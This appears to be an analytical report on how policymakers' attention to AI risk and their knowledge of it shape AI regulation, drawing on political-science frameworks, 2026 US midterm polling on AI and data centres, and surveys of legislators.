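# How policymakers' attention to AI risk and understanding of it affect whether AI can be regulated

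## What salience and knowledge are, and how they bear on regulation

AI regulation is the set of laws and official rules that govern how companies, public bodies and armed forces build and use artificial intelligence. Lawmakers have written or proposed rules against harms ranging from fraud, unfair decisions and lost jobs to catastrophe, and the term "AI risk" covers all of them. The most disputed is loss of control, the risk that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and that nobody can stop or correct them. People who worry about this risk are mostly thinking of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

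Whether a government regulates AI depends partly on whether policymakers pay attention to it and understand it well enough to write rules that work. Elections, courts, lobbying and the economy also affect the outcome. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience. They have studied salience and expertise mostly on older subjects, such as defence spending, company takeovers and banking, and mostly in rich democracies, so how well their theories fit AI remains to be tested.

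### Who decides

In the United States, Congress passes federal statutes, which the president can sign or veto. Each member votes on more subjects than anyone could study, so staff read the evidence, meet the lobbyists and draft much of the text. Legislative capacity is the staff, time, money and in-house expertise a legislature has to examine an issue for itself. Statutes seldom settle the details, which Congress delegates to regulators, the agencies that write and enforce specific rules. The president can direct agencies by executive order. States also legislate. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* counts more than 150 pieces of legislation on AI and algorithmic tools that state legislatures considered between 2019 and 2022. Whether states may regulate AI is disputed, and a 2025 executive order by President Trump, which Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*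 criticises, attempted to bar them from doing so.

In the United Kingdom, ministers introduce most of the bills that become law and the government largely controls the parliamentary timetable, so the attention of a few ministers and civil servants matters more than that of an ordinary member of Parliament. Defence officials in both countries decide much of how the armed forces buy and use AI, usually through internal policy rather than statute.

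Salience can shift decisions from one of these groups to another. The conference paper *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* finds that Congress leaves agencies less discretion in the issue areas that Americans are most likely, over the long run, to call the country's most important problem. Salience at the time a law was enacted predicted little or nothing about discretion once the analysis included the long-run measure. If that holds for AI, a sudden burst of public interest will not by itself lead Congress to decide the details instead of leaving them to regulators.

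### Salience, concern and preference

Salience is how much weight a person or institution gives an issue against others competing for attention. Voting researchers first used the word for the importance a voter attaches to an issue when judging candidates, as Wlezien recounts in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2003), and they gave it an exact form. Suppose a voter compares a candidate's position on every issue with her own. In the simplest version of the model, the candidate loses favour with her in proportion to

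w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

where each d is the distance between the candidate's position and hers on one issue, each w is the weight she gives that issue, and her weights add up to 1. The weights are salience. Because they have a fixed sum, AI can gain weight only if something else loses it.

Suppose a voter is badly frightened of AI and wants the government to license the companies that build it, but also finds food and rent too expensive. In this invented example, she gives prices a weight of 0.9 and AI a weight of 0.1. Candidate A is close to her on prices, at a distance of 1, and far from her on AI, at 5. Candidate B is further from her on prices, at 3, but agrees with her entirely about AI. The weighted distances add up to 1.4 for A and 2.7 for B, so she votes for A, who will not license AI companies. She would switch to B only if the weight of AI rose above about 0.29. Her fear is concern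 and her wish for licences is a policy preference, and although both are strong, neither decided her vote.

WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* draws on 10,492 people who, since 2023, have named the country's most important problem in their own words. The economy and inflation came top across party lines. Polls about AI similarly find that people worry about it more than they treat it as a priority.

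That survey question is the usual measure of salience, and it is a poor one. Wlezien points out that a "problem" combines how much a person cares about an issue with how far things are from what she wants, and respondents name only the issue on which the combination is largest. In American polls from 1973 to 2000, he found that mentions of the economy rose when economic indicators worsened. AI could vanish from the answers because a recession had begun, even if nobody's view of AI had changed. Good Authority makes the same point about crime and health care during a summer of wildfires. Asking for the most important "issue" instead hardly helps. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien 2011) found the two sets of answers strikingly similar. The answers also don't measure what people want done. *Preferences, Problems and Representation* (Jennings and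 Wlezien 2015) compared them with opinions on government spending and found that the two corresponded poorly.

*Political Ideology and Issue Importance* distinguishes the attention that important political actors give an issue from its importance to an individual. Either can be high while the other is low. For example, voters can be anxious about AI while no parliamentary committee holds a hearing on it.

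### Knowledge and knowledge gaps

A decision about AI can call for three kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge of how the systems work. Developers train a large language model on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule, so an engineer cannot simply find and delete the line of code behind a bad answer. The second is knowledge of what current law covers. A swindler who clones a voice with AI already commits fraud, so legislators do not need a new statute to make that a crime. The third is forecasts of how many jobs AI will replace, when it will outperform most professionals, and how likely loss of control is.

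A knowledge gap is the difference between what a decision-maker knows about AI and the undisputed facts that a decision requires. Forecasts can't be used to measure this gap because experts disagree about them. A researcher who gave legislators lower scores for rejecting one camp's forecast would be measuring which camp they belonged to. For example, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that in 2024 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path" and dismissed the idea of "an army of evil robots". Obernolte holds a master's degree in artificial intelligence. He may be wrong about catastrophe, but a lesson on how the technology works is unlikely to correct him.

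Forecasts still bear on knowledge in two ways. First, it is undisputed that experts disagree, so a legislator who believes that all of them expect disaster, or that none do, has a gap in their knowledge. Second, a forecast can become an established fact once someone measures the capability or documents the incident it predicted, and a legislator who does not know about it is then uninformed.

A weakness of this definition is that anyone with an interest in the outcome can try to make a settled fact look disputed. In *Beyond formal politics*, Heinrich calls firms' strategic communication about which issues, goals and methods deserve political consideration "epistemic business power". If such communication makes settled facts look disputed, a test limited to undisputed facts will underestimate ignorance. That is still a safer error than the alternative, which is to count every opponent of a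 policy as ignorant.

### Kingdon's three streams

Attention and knowledge also have to arrive at the right time. The best-known account of timing comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described policymaking as three mostly separate streams, which Signé (2026) sets out in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to deal with, often after complaints about an existing programme or after a focusing event, which is sudden, visible and draws attention to a problem. In the policy stream, analysts and experts develop proposals, and the strongest are technically sound and easy to carry out. The politics stream consists of elections, shifts in the public mood and pressure from organised interests.

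A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, an available proposal and political willingness coincide, so that a law can pass. Usually someone has to help bring the three together. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, describes the people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, who invest time, energy and resources in a solution they favour. They persuade others that it answers the current problem, though the solution may well be older than the problem.

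Salience matters most in the problem and politics streams, and knowledge in the policy stream. Expertise takes years to build, but a policy window may close within months. A legislature that begins to study AI only after a scandal will therefore probably have to use whatever draft already exists, whoever wrote it.

Kingdon was mainly explaining how issues reach the agenda, and many issues that reach it go no further. Signé reports that Herweg and colleagues (2015) refined his account by splitting the window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, which determines whether the proposal becomes law. Veto powers and party numbers matter most in the decision window. A hearing on AI or a minister's promise of a bill is therefore evidence only of an agenda window.

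Scholars have also used the framework loosely. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied it, and they repeat a complaint from an earlier review that the framework's users share a vocabulary but not definitions. This creates a risk of circular reasoning, because anyone who knows that a law passed can look back and find that the streams met. A claim that a window was open therefore needs evidence from before the vote.

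Early American state laws on AI offer something closer to a test. Jacobson and colleagues surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced the debates over AI laws enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found that the parties had opportunities to cooperate, in large part because the subject was new, with unclear boundaries and no strong tie to either party. Sponsors could place a bill in whichever policy area, such as insurance pricing, they expected to cause the least trouble. These opportunities shrank as lobbying became more coordinated and proposals more demanding. All the laws they traced had passed, so the study doesn't show how often similar bills failed under the same conditions.

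### Quiet politics

Most policy gets made while few voters are watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. He used the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on issues that few voters follow, where organised interests with expertise have the most influence. In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), he wrote that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He attributes that power to lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, and much less to campaign donations.

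Legislators defer to business because governments need its expertise to understand technical matters, as Morgan and Ibsen explain in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*. When the public starts to follow a dull subject, deference becomes politically damaging. The blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, which were a technical matter until the energy company Enron collapsed. After that, the quiet methods became much less effective.

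*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, formally models how a lack of technical knowledge affects regulation. In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different rules would do, but the agency can learn this only by monitoring the firm's efforts at self-regulation, so it depends heavily on the firm's cooperation. In a post announcing his *new working paper* (2011), McCarty concluded that where policymaking is complex, policy tends to lean towards the industry's interests. He had finance in mind, but frontier AI fits the description well, since the developers know most about their own models.

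Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, counted more than 3,500 lobbyists in the United States who reported working on AI issues, most of them for corporate interests. The count includes work on data centres and autonomous vehicles, and the number of lobbyists is a weak measure of influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* looked at persuasion more directly. It found 249 cases that fitted patterns of industry capture in 100 news stories published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits. These cases often involved the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The negotiations and summits were well publicised, which suggests that companies keep trying to shape policy after an issue attracts public attention.

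Culpepper has since conceded, in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), that firms have learned to fight in public. A united industry can still win there by framing the question in the press, as Swiss business associations did when they defeated an inheritance tax. He adds two qualifications that matter for AI. Companies lose much of their advantage when they disagree among themselves, and other groups can also do well away from public attention. Danish trade unions have used the same quiet methods, which implies that a small group of safety specialists might do so too.

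### Four combinations

William Gormley argued in 1986 that regulatory politics varies with an issue's salience and complexity, and he identified four common patterns, each with its own participants and pathologies. Complexity is a property of the issue and is high for nearly everything in AI, whereas policymakers' knowledge can differ between two legislatures considering the same bill. Replacing complexity with knowledge in Gormley's scheme gives four hypotheses.

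| | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Low salience** | Neglect: legislators turn to other matters and companies carry on under existing law | Rules shaped by industry or specialists: the few people who follow the subject settle it among themselves |
| **High salience** | Hasty or symbolic law: legislators want to show action and pass what is at hand | Workable regulation: legislators have a reason to act and can tell a sound proposal from a poor one |

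"Knowledge" means what the people writing a rule know themselves or can learn from their staff, a regulator or outsiders. When salience is low, it matters a great deal who the outsiders are. Officials with independent experts will probably get a rule shaped by those experts, while officials who rely on companies will probably get one shaped by the companies. McCarty's argument implies that even a poorly informed legislature would get a rule shaped by companies if it were obliged to legislate, so neglect and industry influence cannot be sharply separated. "Workable" means that a rule, whether or not it is wise, names a duty, gives someone the power to enforce it and matches how AI systems behave.

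Substantial AI laws from legislatures that barely followed the subject would count against the prediction of neglect. Rules that passed with little public attention despite industry opposition would count against the prediction that companies have the advantage. Precise, enforceable statutes from alarmed and badly informed legislators would contradict the prediction of hasty law. The early state laws seem to fit the low-salience, high-knowledge case, since Jacobson and colleagues attribute the laws' success partly to legislators' deference to nonpartisan experts and partly to the industries that AI was disrupting.

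From a regulator's point of view, the wrong part of the subject may also become salient. Signé summarises work by Schiff (2024) on social media and Congress, which found that public attention to AI led policymakers' attention in discussions of economics but not of ethics. Leicht, in *Seductive Salience*, doubts that rising attention will make AI itself a deciding issue in politics. A legislature could become intensely interested in AI and jobs without giving any more thought to loss of control, so high salience for "AI" in general does not put every AI risk in the bottom row of the table.

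Of the four predictions, the prediction of workable regulation is the most open to doubt. Jacobson and colleagues expect the sectors that voters notice most to be harder for industry to capture but also more prone to partisan conflict. Attentive, well-informed legislators may understand a proposal and still vote it down because it came from the other party.

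## How much AI matters to voters

Polls differ widely on how much AI matters to American voters, mostly because they ask different questions. In the weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which decided control of Congress, several organisations asked about AI and got results ranging from 3% to 84%. Many people agree that AI is dangerous, fewer call it important to their vote, and very few rank any part of it above every other issue. All of these polls sampled Americans, so the results may not hold for the United Kingdom.

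### What each question measures

The highest figures come from statements that people only had to accept or reject. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 3,526 registered voters, which CNA reported in October, 84% saw AI as a threat to American workers and 62% said it could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. These answers measure belief, but the second doesn't show how likely people think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and someone who expects it within five years can both truthfully agree that it could happen.

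Agreement with a prompted statement overstates how much an issue matters to people. The pollster raises the subject, so a person who had not thought about AI all year can still give an answer. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. And respondents can say that many things worry them without having to choose between them. In the same poll, 74% saw competition from foreign workers as a threat to American workers, 73% said the same of large corporations and 60% of illegal immigration, which was 24 points behind AI. But when Pew asked what mattered to people's votes, immigration was 15 points ahead of AI.

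Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in October how important each of 16 issues was to their vote. AI came eleventh, with 44% calling it very important, just behind abortion and gun policy and far behind the economy (84%). Among supporters of Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% among supporters of Republican ones. This question comes closer to measuring salience because it is about the vote, but respondents didn't have to choose between issues. Pew's percentages imply that the average voter called about eight of the 16 issues very important. In the voting model described earlier, those eight issues would share a fixed amount of weight. AI received only about 5% of all "very important" answers.

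National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports that about four in ten registered voters in the AP-NORC poll wanted Congress to make new laws on AI a high priority, compared with about eight in ten for lowering living costs and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran. A similar share gave high priority to investigating the Trump administration. The answers depend both on how much voters care about AI and on whether they want new laws. A voter who follows AI closely but thinks regulation would ruin the industry will give AI laws a low priority, as will someone who never thinks about AI.

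Quinnipiac's September poll produced a much larger number. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI development, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*. Tim Malloy, a Quinnipiac analyst, described the alternative as a candidate who is "more go, go, go". The question contrasts the candidates only on AI, but real candidates differ on other issues too. The invented voter in the previous section, who fears AI but votes on prices, would tell Quinnipiac that she prefers the candidate who supports guardrails, then vote for the opponent because of prices.

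Support falls sharply when people have to name their priorities. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), Boudreau's survey report for the progressive pollster Navigator Research, 16% of respondents named AI as a policy priority. That was more than double the share in December 2025, but far below the shares who named the cost of living and jobs. Just before the election, Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters for the top issue in deciding how to vote. *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) reports that 48% said the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, which leaves about 13% for AI, every other issue and people who had no answer.

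The strictest format is an open question with no list of answers. Gallup has asked its open "most important problem" question for decades, and the WashU survey also used it. The Economist/YouGov (2026) combined both formats in an early October poll, with an open question on the most important issue near the start and questions on the pace and regulation of AI much later. The order matters because people who have just answered several minutes of questions about AI will have it in mind when asked to name an issue.

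Open questions instead understate how much voters care about an issue, because one that ranks second or third for half the country can score close to zero. They also hide connections between issues. An NBC News poll in October found that only 3% of voters called AI data centres the country's most important issue. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that people dislike data centres mainly because they expect higher electricity bills, so some of the many voters who answered "cost of living" were partly complaining about data centres. This is plausible, but the same reasoning would make almost any issue a cost-of-living issue, and the poll cannot show how many voters made the connection.

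Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, allow the clearest comparison between polls because pollsters asked about them in so many ways. Nearly three-quarters of voters Quinnipiac polled opposed having one in their community. In the final Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42% called limiting their construction very important or the most important issue. In NBC's poll, only 3% put data centres first among issues. These figures can all be accurate because the questions differed, but citing only one of them could make the issue look huge or trivial.

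### The issues inside "AI"

A survey item called "artificial intelligence" covers several largely unrelated problems. An accountant who expects to lose her job, a parent whose child confides in a chatbot, a farmer with a data centre planned next door and an engineer worried about loss of control could all tell Pew that AI is very important to their vote, but they want different things from government. The accountant might want retraining or unemployment insurance, and the parent might want age checks and limits on how chatbots talk to children. The farmer needs a planning decision from the local council. The engineer wants someone to test frontier AI before its release, which a council cannot arrange.

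A legislator can therefore learn little from Pew's 44% about which bill voters want. AP-NORC's item on "new laws" has the same weakness, and neither poll's list separates children's safety from the rest. The Reuters/Ipsos poll did ask about several of the problems individually, including jobs, humanity's future and military strikes. It found that 57% of voters thought the government should not use AI to choose the target of a strike. AI's environmental impact is another separate worry, and PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans had become more concerned about it over the past year.

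Data centres stand out because voters' opinions about them are so lopsided. Pew found that 61% of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres in the voters' area, while 8% like such leaders. The split was 75% to 5% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 44% to 14% among supporters of Republican candidates, with 42% of the Republican group indifferent.

Support for data centres also depends on how the question is worded. In a survey for Salute, a company that provides services to data centres, 41% of Americans said they would support a new AI data centre in their region and 27% said they would oppose it. Support rose to 48% when the question presented data centres as part of a competition with China, as Clark reports in *After Playing the Villain in the Midterms, Data Center Operators Regroup* (2026). Gallup found 71% opposed to local construction.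 Some of the gap may be because a region is larger than a neighbourhood, and Salute has an interest in the result. November's votes on local measures fit Gallup's figure much better than Salute's.

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters think AI does more harm than good and that these voters oppose data centres in their community, while voters who think AI will help society are more open to them. This correlation, from a single survey, doesn't show that anger about data centres will lead to concern about other AI risks, as campaigners focused on those risks might hope. People who already disliked AI may have turned against data centres, rather than the other way round.

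Objections to data centres are mostly local. Residents in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complain about noise, falling property values and the use of energy and water. A council can resolve all of these complaints by refusing planning permission, without anyone examining an AI model. Support for limiting data centres also only partly overlaps with support for regulating AI. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation of AI but only 43% wanted limits on building data centres, so at least 18% wanted the regulation without the limits.

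Growing opposition to data centres doesn't seem to have made people more afraid of AI in general, though comparing the timing is only a rough check. Boudreau found that opposition to local data centres jumped between December 2025 and September 2026. The share of people who think AI could endanger humanity was about the same in October 2026 as in August 2025. Opposition to AI choosing military targets rose from 49% to 57% over the same period, but the United States went to war with Iran in between, which may explain the rise. Anger about data centres could still make people pay more attention to AI's risks without changing their minds about them, but the evidence suggests that campaigners shouldn't count on it.

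Local opposition to data centres may also fade. *Data Center Opposition, Like Fractivism, Is Likely to Fade*, a post on a pro-industry blog, quotes the reporter Kevin Killough, who compares the opposition with the campaign against fracking. That campaign won bans in New York and the United Kingdom but did not stop the American industry from growing. Killough notes, however, that companies can build data centres almost anywhere, while fracking took place only where there was shale, so many more communities will have to deal with data centres.

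### Whether AI moved votes in the midterms

Data centres came up in the state elections of November 2025, but Fortune (2025) noted that no exit poll had yet shown whether people voted with them in mind. In 2026, CBS News exit polling found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, that large majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one in their community, and that most of those opponents voted for Democrats. CBS News (2026) reported on election night that Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had made data centres central to his campaign, won a Senate seat in Ohio with the support of voters who opposed them. A Hart Research exit poll published by the campaign group Climate Power found that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*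 (2026).

These results are weaker than they look. A voter can call any number of issues a "major factor", just as with Pew's "very important". When the AP Voter Poll asked for the most important problem facing the country, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. An advantage on an issue, like the one Hart found, also doesn't mean the issue changed anyone's vote.

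Opponents of data centres mostly voted Democratic, but this is even weaker evidence that the issue changed votes. Quinnipiac found that 85% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. At those rates, a group of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans would include 140 opponents. If everyone in the group voted for their own party regardless of the issue, 61% of the opponents would still vote Democratic. An exit poll interviews each voter only once. To find out whether the issue changed votes, researchers would have to follow the same voters over the campaign or compare similar places with and without a planned data centre.

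CBS News also found direct evidence that many voters did not change their vote over data centres. Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In its broader account of the result, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on President Trump and cited the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and Iran, but not AI, as explanations.

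Campaign advertising at first seems to support the same conclusion. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, notes that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Its explanation is that Republican candidates had turned against data centres too, so Democrats could not use the issue to set themselves apart. In the voting model, if both candidates are equally close to a voter on an issue, it adds the same amount to both totals and cannot affect her choice, however much weight she gives it. Another possible explanation is that Democrats in difficult races were more willing to try a new message and would have done badly anyway.

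The evidence suggests that data centres changed few votes nationally but may have changed some in places like Ohio, where the candidates disagreed about them. There is even less evidence that other AI risks changed votes, because the main exit-poll questions were about data centres. If a voter opposed a data centre because of her electricity bill, that does not show whether she thinks companies should have to test frontier AI.

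Unlike the congressional elections, local ballot measures let people vote on data centres without also weighing party, the president's record and Iran. There were 41 measures in ten states, and the side that opposed data centres won 39 of them by Reason's count, or 40 by Killough's. Only 17 of the measures were full or partial bans. They appeared only where someone had cared enough to put them on the ballot, so they are a poor guide to opinion in the whole country. Still, they turned opinion into local rules far more directly than the congressional elections did.

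### How a mid-ranked issue can still influence politicians

Politicians began reacting well before the election. In August the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republicans to the Senate, warned technology companies in a private memo that Brown's attacks on data centres were "significantly more effective" than his party's traditional messages, according to TechRadar's *Fox News’ pro-data center coverage explodes 420% following GOP warning* (2026). The same month Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had spent years attracting data centres to the state, paused permits for new ones until regulators could audit their effects. Waldman describes this reversal in *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash* (2026), but acknowledges that the technology backlash was not the most important issue in the election. Reason reports, however, that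 campaign operatives from both parties told the New York Post shortly before the election that attacks on data centres were working poorly.

Abbott's decision makes sense even if few people choose a candidate based on data centres. In Pew's poll, 43% of voters disliked "a lot" leaders who support local data centres, while 3% liked them a lot. A politician who turns against data centres therefore pleases many voters and annoys very few people outside the industry. If her opponent does the same, the issue may change policy without affecting who wins.

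A small group of voters can also decide a close race. If 3% of a district's voters, the share in NBC's poll, cared about data centres above everything else and all switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by six percentage points. Many of them would have voted for the same candidate anyway, so the real effect would be smaller.

Primaries, in which voters choose a party's candidate, can give such a group more influence because fewer people vote in them. If 20,000 people vote in one party's primary and 2,000 of them are from the group of 3,000, the group makes up a tenth of the voters. Because the candidates all belong to the same party, voters also can't choose between them by party, which gives them more reason to compare positions on a single issue. This pressure would probably be stronger in Democratic primaries, since Pew found that more Democratic supporters call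 AI very important.

Donors have a similar advantage. A voter has one vote and must cast it for a candidate with positions on many issues, whereas a donor can give money because of AI alone, and in several states. Both AI companies and their opponents spend money on campaigns, so donations can push politicians in either direction.

Politicians also think about what voters might come to care about, which political scientists call latent opinion. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters said the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Most of those people probably voted on other issues. But after a serious accident, an opponent could use an incumbent's record on AI in an advertisement, so a cautious incumbent may prefer to have supported a bill beforehand.

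That pressure is probably weakest for loss of control. Most voters believe it could happen, but the autumn polls do not identify a group that votes on it, and there is no building site to bring neighbours to a council meeting. Legislators are therefore freer to follow their own judgement on loss of control than on data centres, and their personal beliefs about it matter more.

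## What legislators think about AI risk and how much they say they know

Most elected officials who answer surveys about AI say the government should regulate it, and few say they understand it well. The largest of these surveys took place in 2022 and 2023, and they relied on officials to rate their own knowledge. No published survey seems to ask members of Congress what they know about AI or what they think about the risk of losing control of it. The best recent evidence on Congress comes from polls of staff and from what members say in meetings.

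### Four surveys of elected officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes two surveys of elected officials in American counties, cities and townships, the second conducted about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators a survey on AI policy. YouGov questioned British members of Parliament for *MP survey 2023* (2023), by Appraise, a network for people who work in AI policy and advocacy. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* describes the newest survey, an anonymous poll of Ohio's legislature.

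| Survey | Who answered | When | Number | How they relate to the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatz and colleagues | US local elected officials | Spring 2022 and spring 2023 | 524, then 504 | Random samples from places with more than 1,000 residents |
| Jacobson and colleagues | State legislators in 44 states | Late 2021 to early 2022 | 129 | About 2% of those invited |
| Appraise | British MPs | 3–31 May 2023 | 108 | About a sixth of the House of Commons |
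| Axios | Ohio state legislators | 2 March 2026 | 40 | About 30% of the legislature |

The three older surveys are out of date. They took place before data centres became an election issue, and about half of the MPs who sat in the Commons in May 2023 left at the general election of July 2024. The surveys are still useful as evidence of how officials reacted when AI first became prominent.

### Support for regulation

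Between 2022 and 2023, the share of local officials who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues questioned different officials each year, so they could not track whether individual officials changed their minds. The difference between the two parties' increases was not statistically significant, so the study is weak evidence that support rose more among Republicans.

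Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who expected AI's overall effect up to the year 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. There was no statistically significant change in what they expected AI to do to jobs, surveillance or democracy, or in their support for any specific policy. One explanation is that officials heard much more about AI because of ChatGPT and came to feel that somebody should be in charge, but didn't study which rules would help. Another is that each official saw only five of the 15 specific policies, which left roughly 170 answers per policy each year, too few to detect a modest change in support.

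Members of the European Parliament may have reacted less. CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study of parliamentary documents by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer, who found that the Parliament hardly changed how it talked about AI between 2020 and 2024, even after ChatGPT's release. But the Parliament was already calling for regulation, so its position had less room to change. Official documents also record agreed wording, which can stay the same while individual members become more worried. There seems to be no survey of the members.

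Officials, like voters, can agree that the government "should" regulate AI without giving anything up. In the state survey, support varied greatly with the wording of the question. Of the legislators who answered, 96% supported the "careful management" of AI, which hardly any politician would oppose. When Jacobson and colleagues made them choose, 65% said it was better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 73% called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something fairly easy to address. Only 45% said they would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, although only a privacy law had more support.

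The parties disagreed about what regulation should look like. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most of the other Republicans preferred looser government oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Local officials also split by party. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats of nearly every policy, including rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, which 72% of all local officials supported. Stricter data privacy had 80% support, with no significant difference between the parties.

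Republican state legislators were about 31 percentage points less supportive than Democrats of building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI. So even if both parties accept that officials know too little about AI, they may not agree to hire experts.

Republicans and Democrats also differed on whom to consult. When they ranked seven groups by how important it was to listen to each, Republicans put private companies much higher than Democrats did, while Democrats gave more weight to the federal government, international bodies and academics. Culpepper's and McCarty's arguments imply that relying on companies for advice will tilt the rules in the companies' favour. Consulting academics may help avoid this, because both parties on average ranked them second for advice on AI's ethical and social implications.

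### How much officials say they know

Just over half of local officials (52%, or 54% in the body of the paper) said they would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI in their current position, while 30% said they would. Hatz and colleagues conclude that the surge of national attention to AI had not yet made local officials feel more prepared. If so, attention rose faster than knowledge, a combination that the first section's table links to hasty or symbolic law.

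In the same surveys, 57% of these officials thought their local government was unlikely to face decisions about AI in the next few years. By 2026, councils across the country faced one kind of AI decision, on proposals for data centres.

British MPs sounded even less sure of themselves. In the Appraise survey, 23% felt they understood what AI meant for citizens and society, while 44% felt optimistic about it. At least 21% of MPs were therefore optimistic about AI without claiming to understand its implications. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* adds that only 6% thought existing regulators had the skills or expertise to deal with AI, with almost no difference between Conservative and Labour MPs. The government planned at the time to leave AI to those regulators. The other 94% did not necessarily think the regulators were incompetent, because an MP who knew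 nothing about them would also have been unlikely to express confidence.

Axios reports that in Ohio, 38% of the legislators were undecided about whether the government should use AI more in its own work, and 39% were undecided about whether students should use it for schoolwork. Most of them used AI in their own jobs.

All of these answers are poor measures of a knowledge gap. A legislator who has used a chatbot every day for a year may feel well informed but believe an engineer can find and delete the line of code behind a bad answer. Another may have read a great deal and feel badly informed because she has seen how much experts disagree. Self-ratings would wrongly rank the first above the second. They may be more useful for predicting behaviour, since a legislator who feels ignorant has a reason to ask for help, and one who feels informed may not.

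Some of the questions are also about things nobody knows. Understanding what AI means for "citizens and society" largely requires forecasting, so an MP who said he didn't understand it may have been honest about that uncertainty. About a quarter of local officials said they did not know how AI would affect the chance of a war between great powers. Hatz and colleagues point out that such answers may reflect the difficulty of forecasting rather than ignorance of AI.

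A proper test would measure whether legislators know the settled facts they need to vote on a particular bill, such as whether existing law already covers voice-cloning fraud. A legislator could answer correctly and still oppose the bill.

Legislators' use of AI is not a substitute for such a test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes lawmakers and aides who use AI to write speeches, sort letters from constituents, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. This teaches them what chatbots are good at, but little about how developers test models or what current law covers. It could even hide a knowledge gap, because a member can now read out a fluent, technical question they don't understand to the head of the AI company whose product may have written it.

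### Who chooses to answer

Only about 2% of the state legislators replied, and the email told them that the survey was about AI, so those interested in AI had more reason to open it. If legislators who wanted to start regulating immediately were twice as likely to reply as the others, the survey's 65% would correspond to about 48% of all state legislators, which is less than a majority. Nobody knows whether the real difference in reply rates was that large, or even which group was more likely to reply.

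The party imbalance among respondents is a smaller problem. Republicans were 65% of respondents but 54% of state legislators. Reweighting the answers to match the true party balance raises overall support for formal regulation from about 48% to 51%.

Surveys of busy politicians and their staff normally get low response rates. The Congressional Management Foundation's *State of the Congress 2024* (2024) invited more than 2,700 senior congressional aides to answer questions about how Congress works, and 138 (5%) did. YouGov's sample of MPs matched the make-up of the Commons, which helps with party balance but cannot correct for interest in AI. If politicians interested in AI are more likely to respond, the share of all politicians who feel well informed is probably lower than the surveys suggest.

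### Congress and its staff

What congressional staff know about AI may matter as much as what members know. Noveck (2025) told Congress that its committees have roughly 40% fewer staff than in 1980. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes "a dearth of technical talent overall, but especially on the right".

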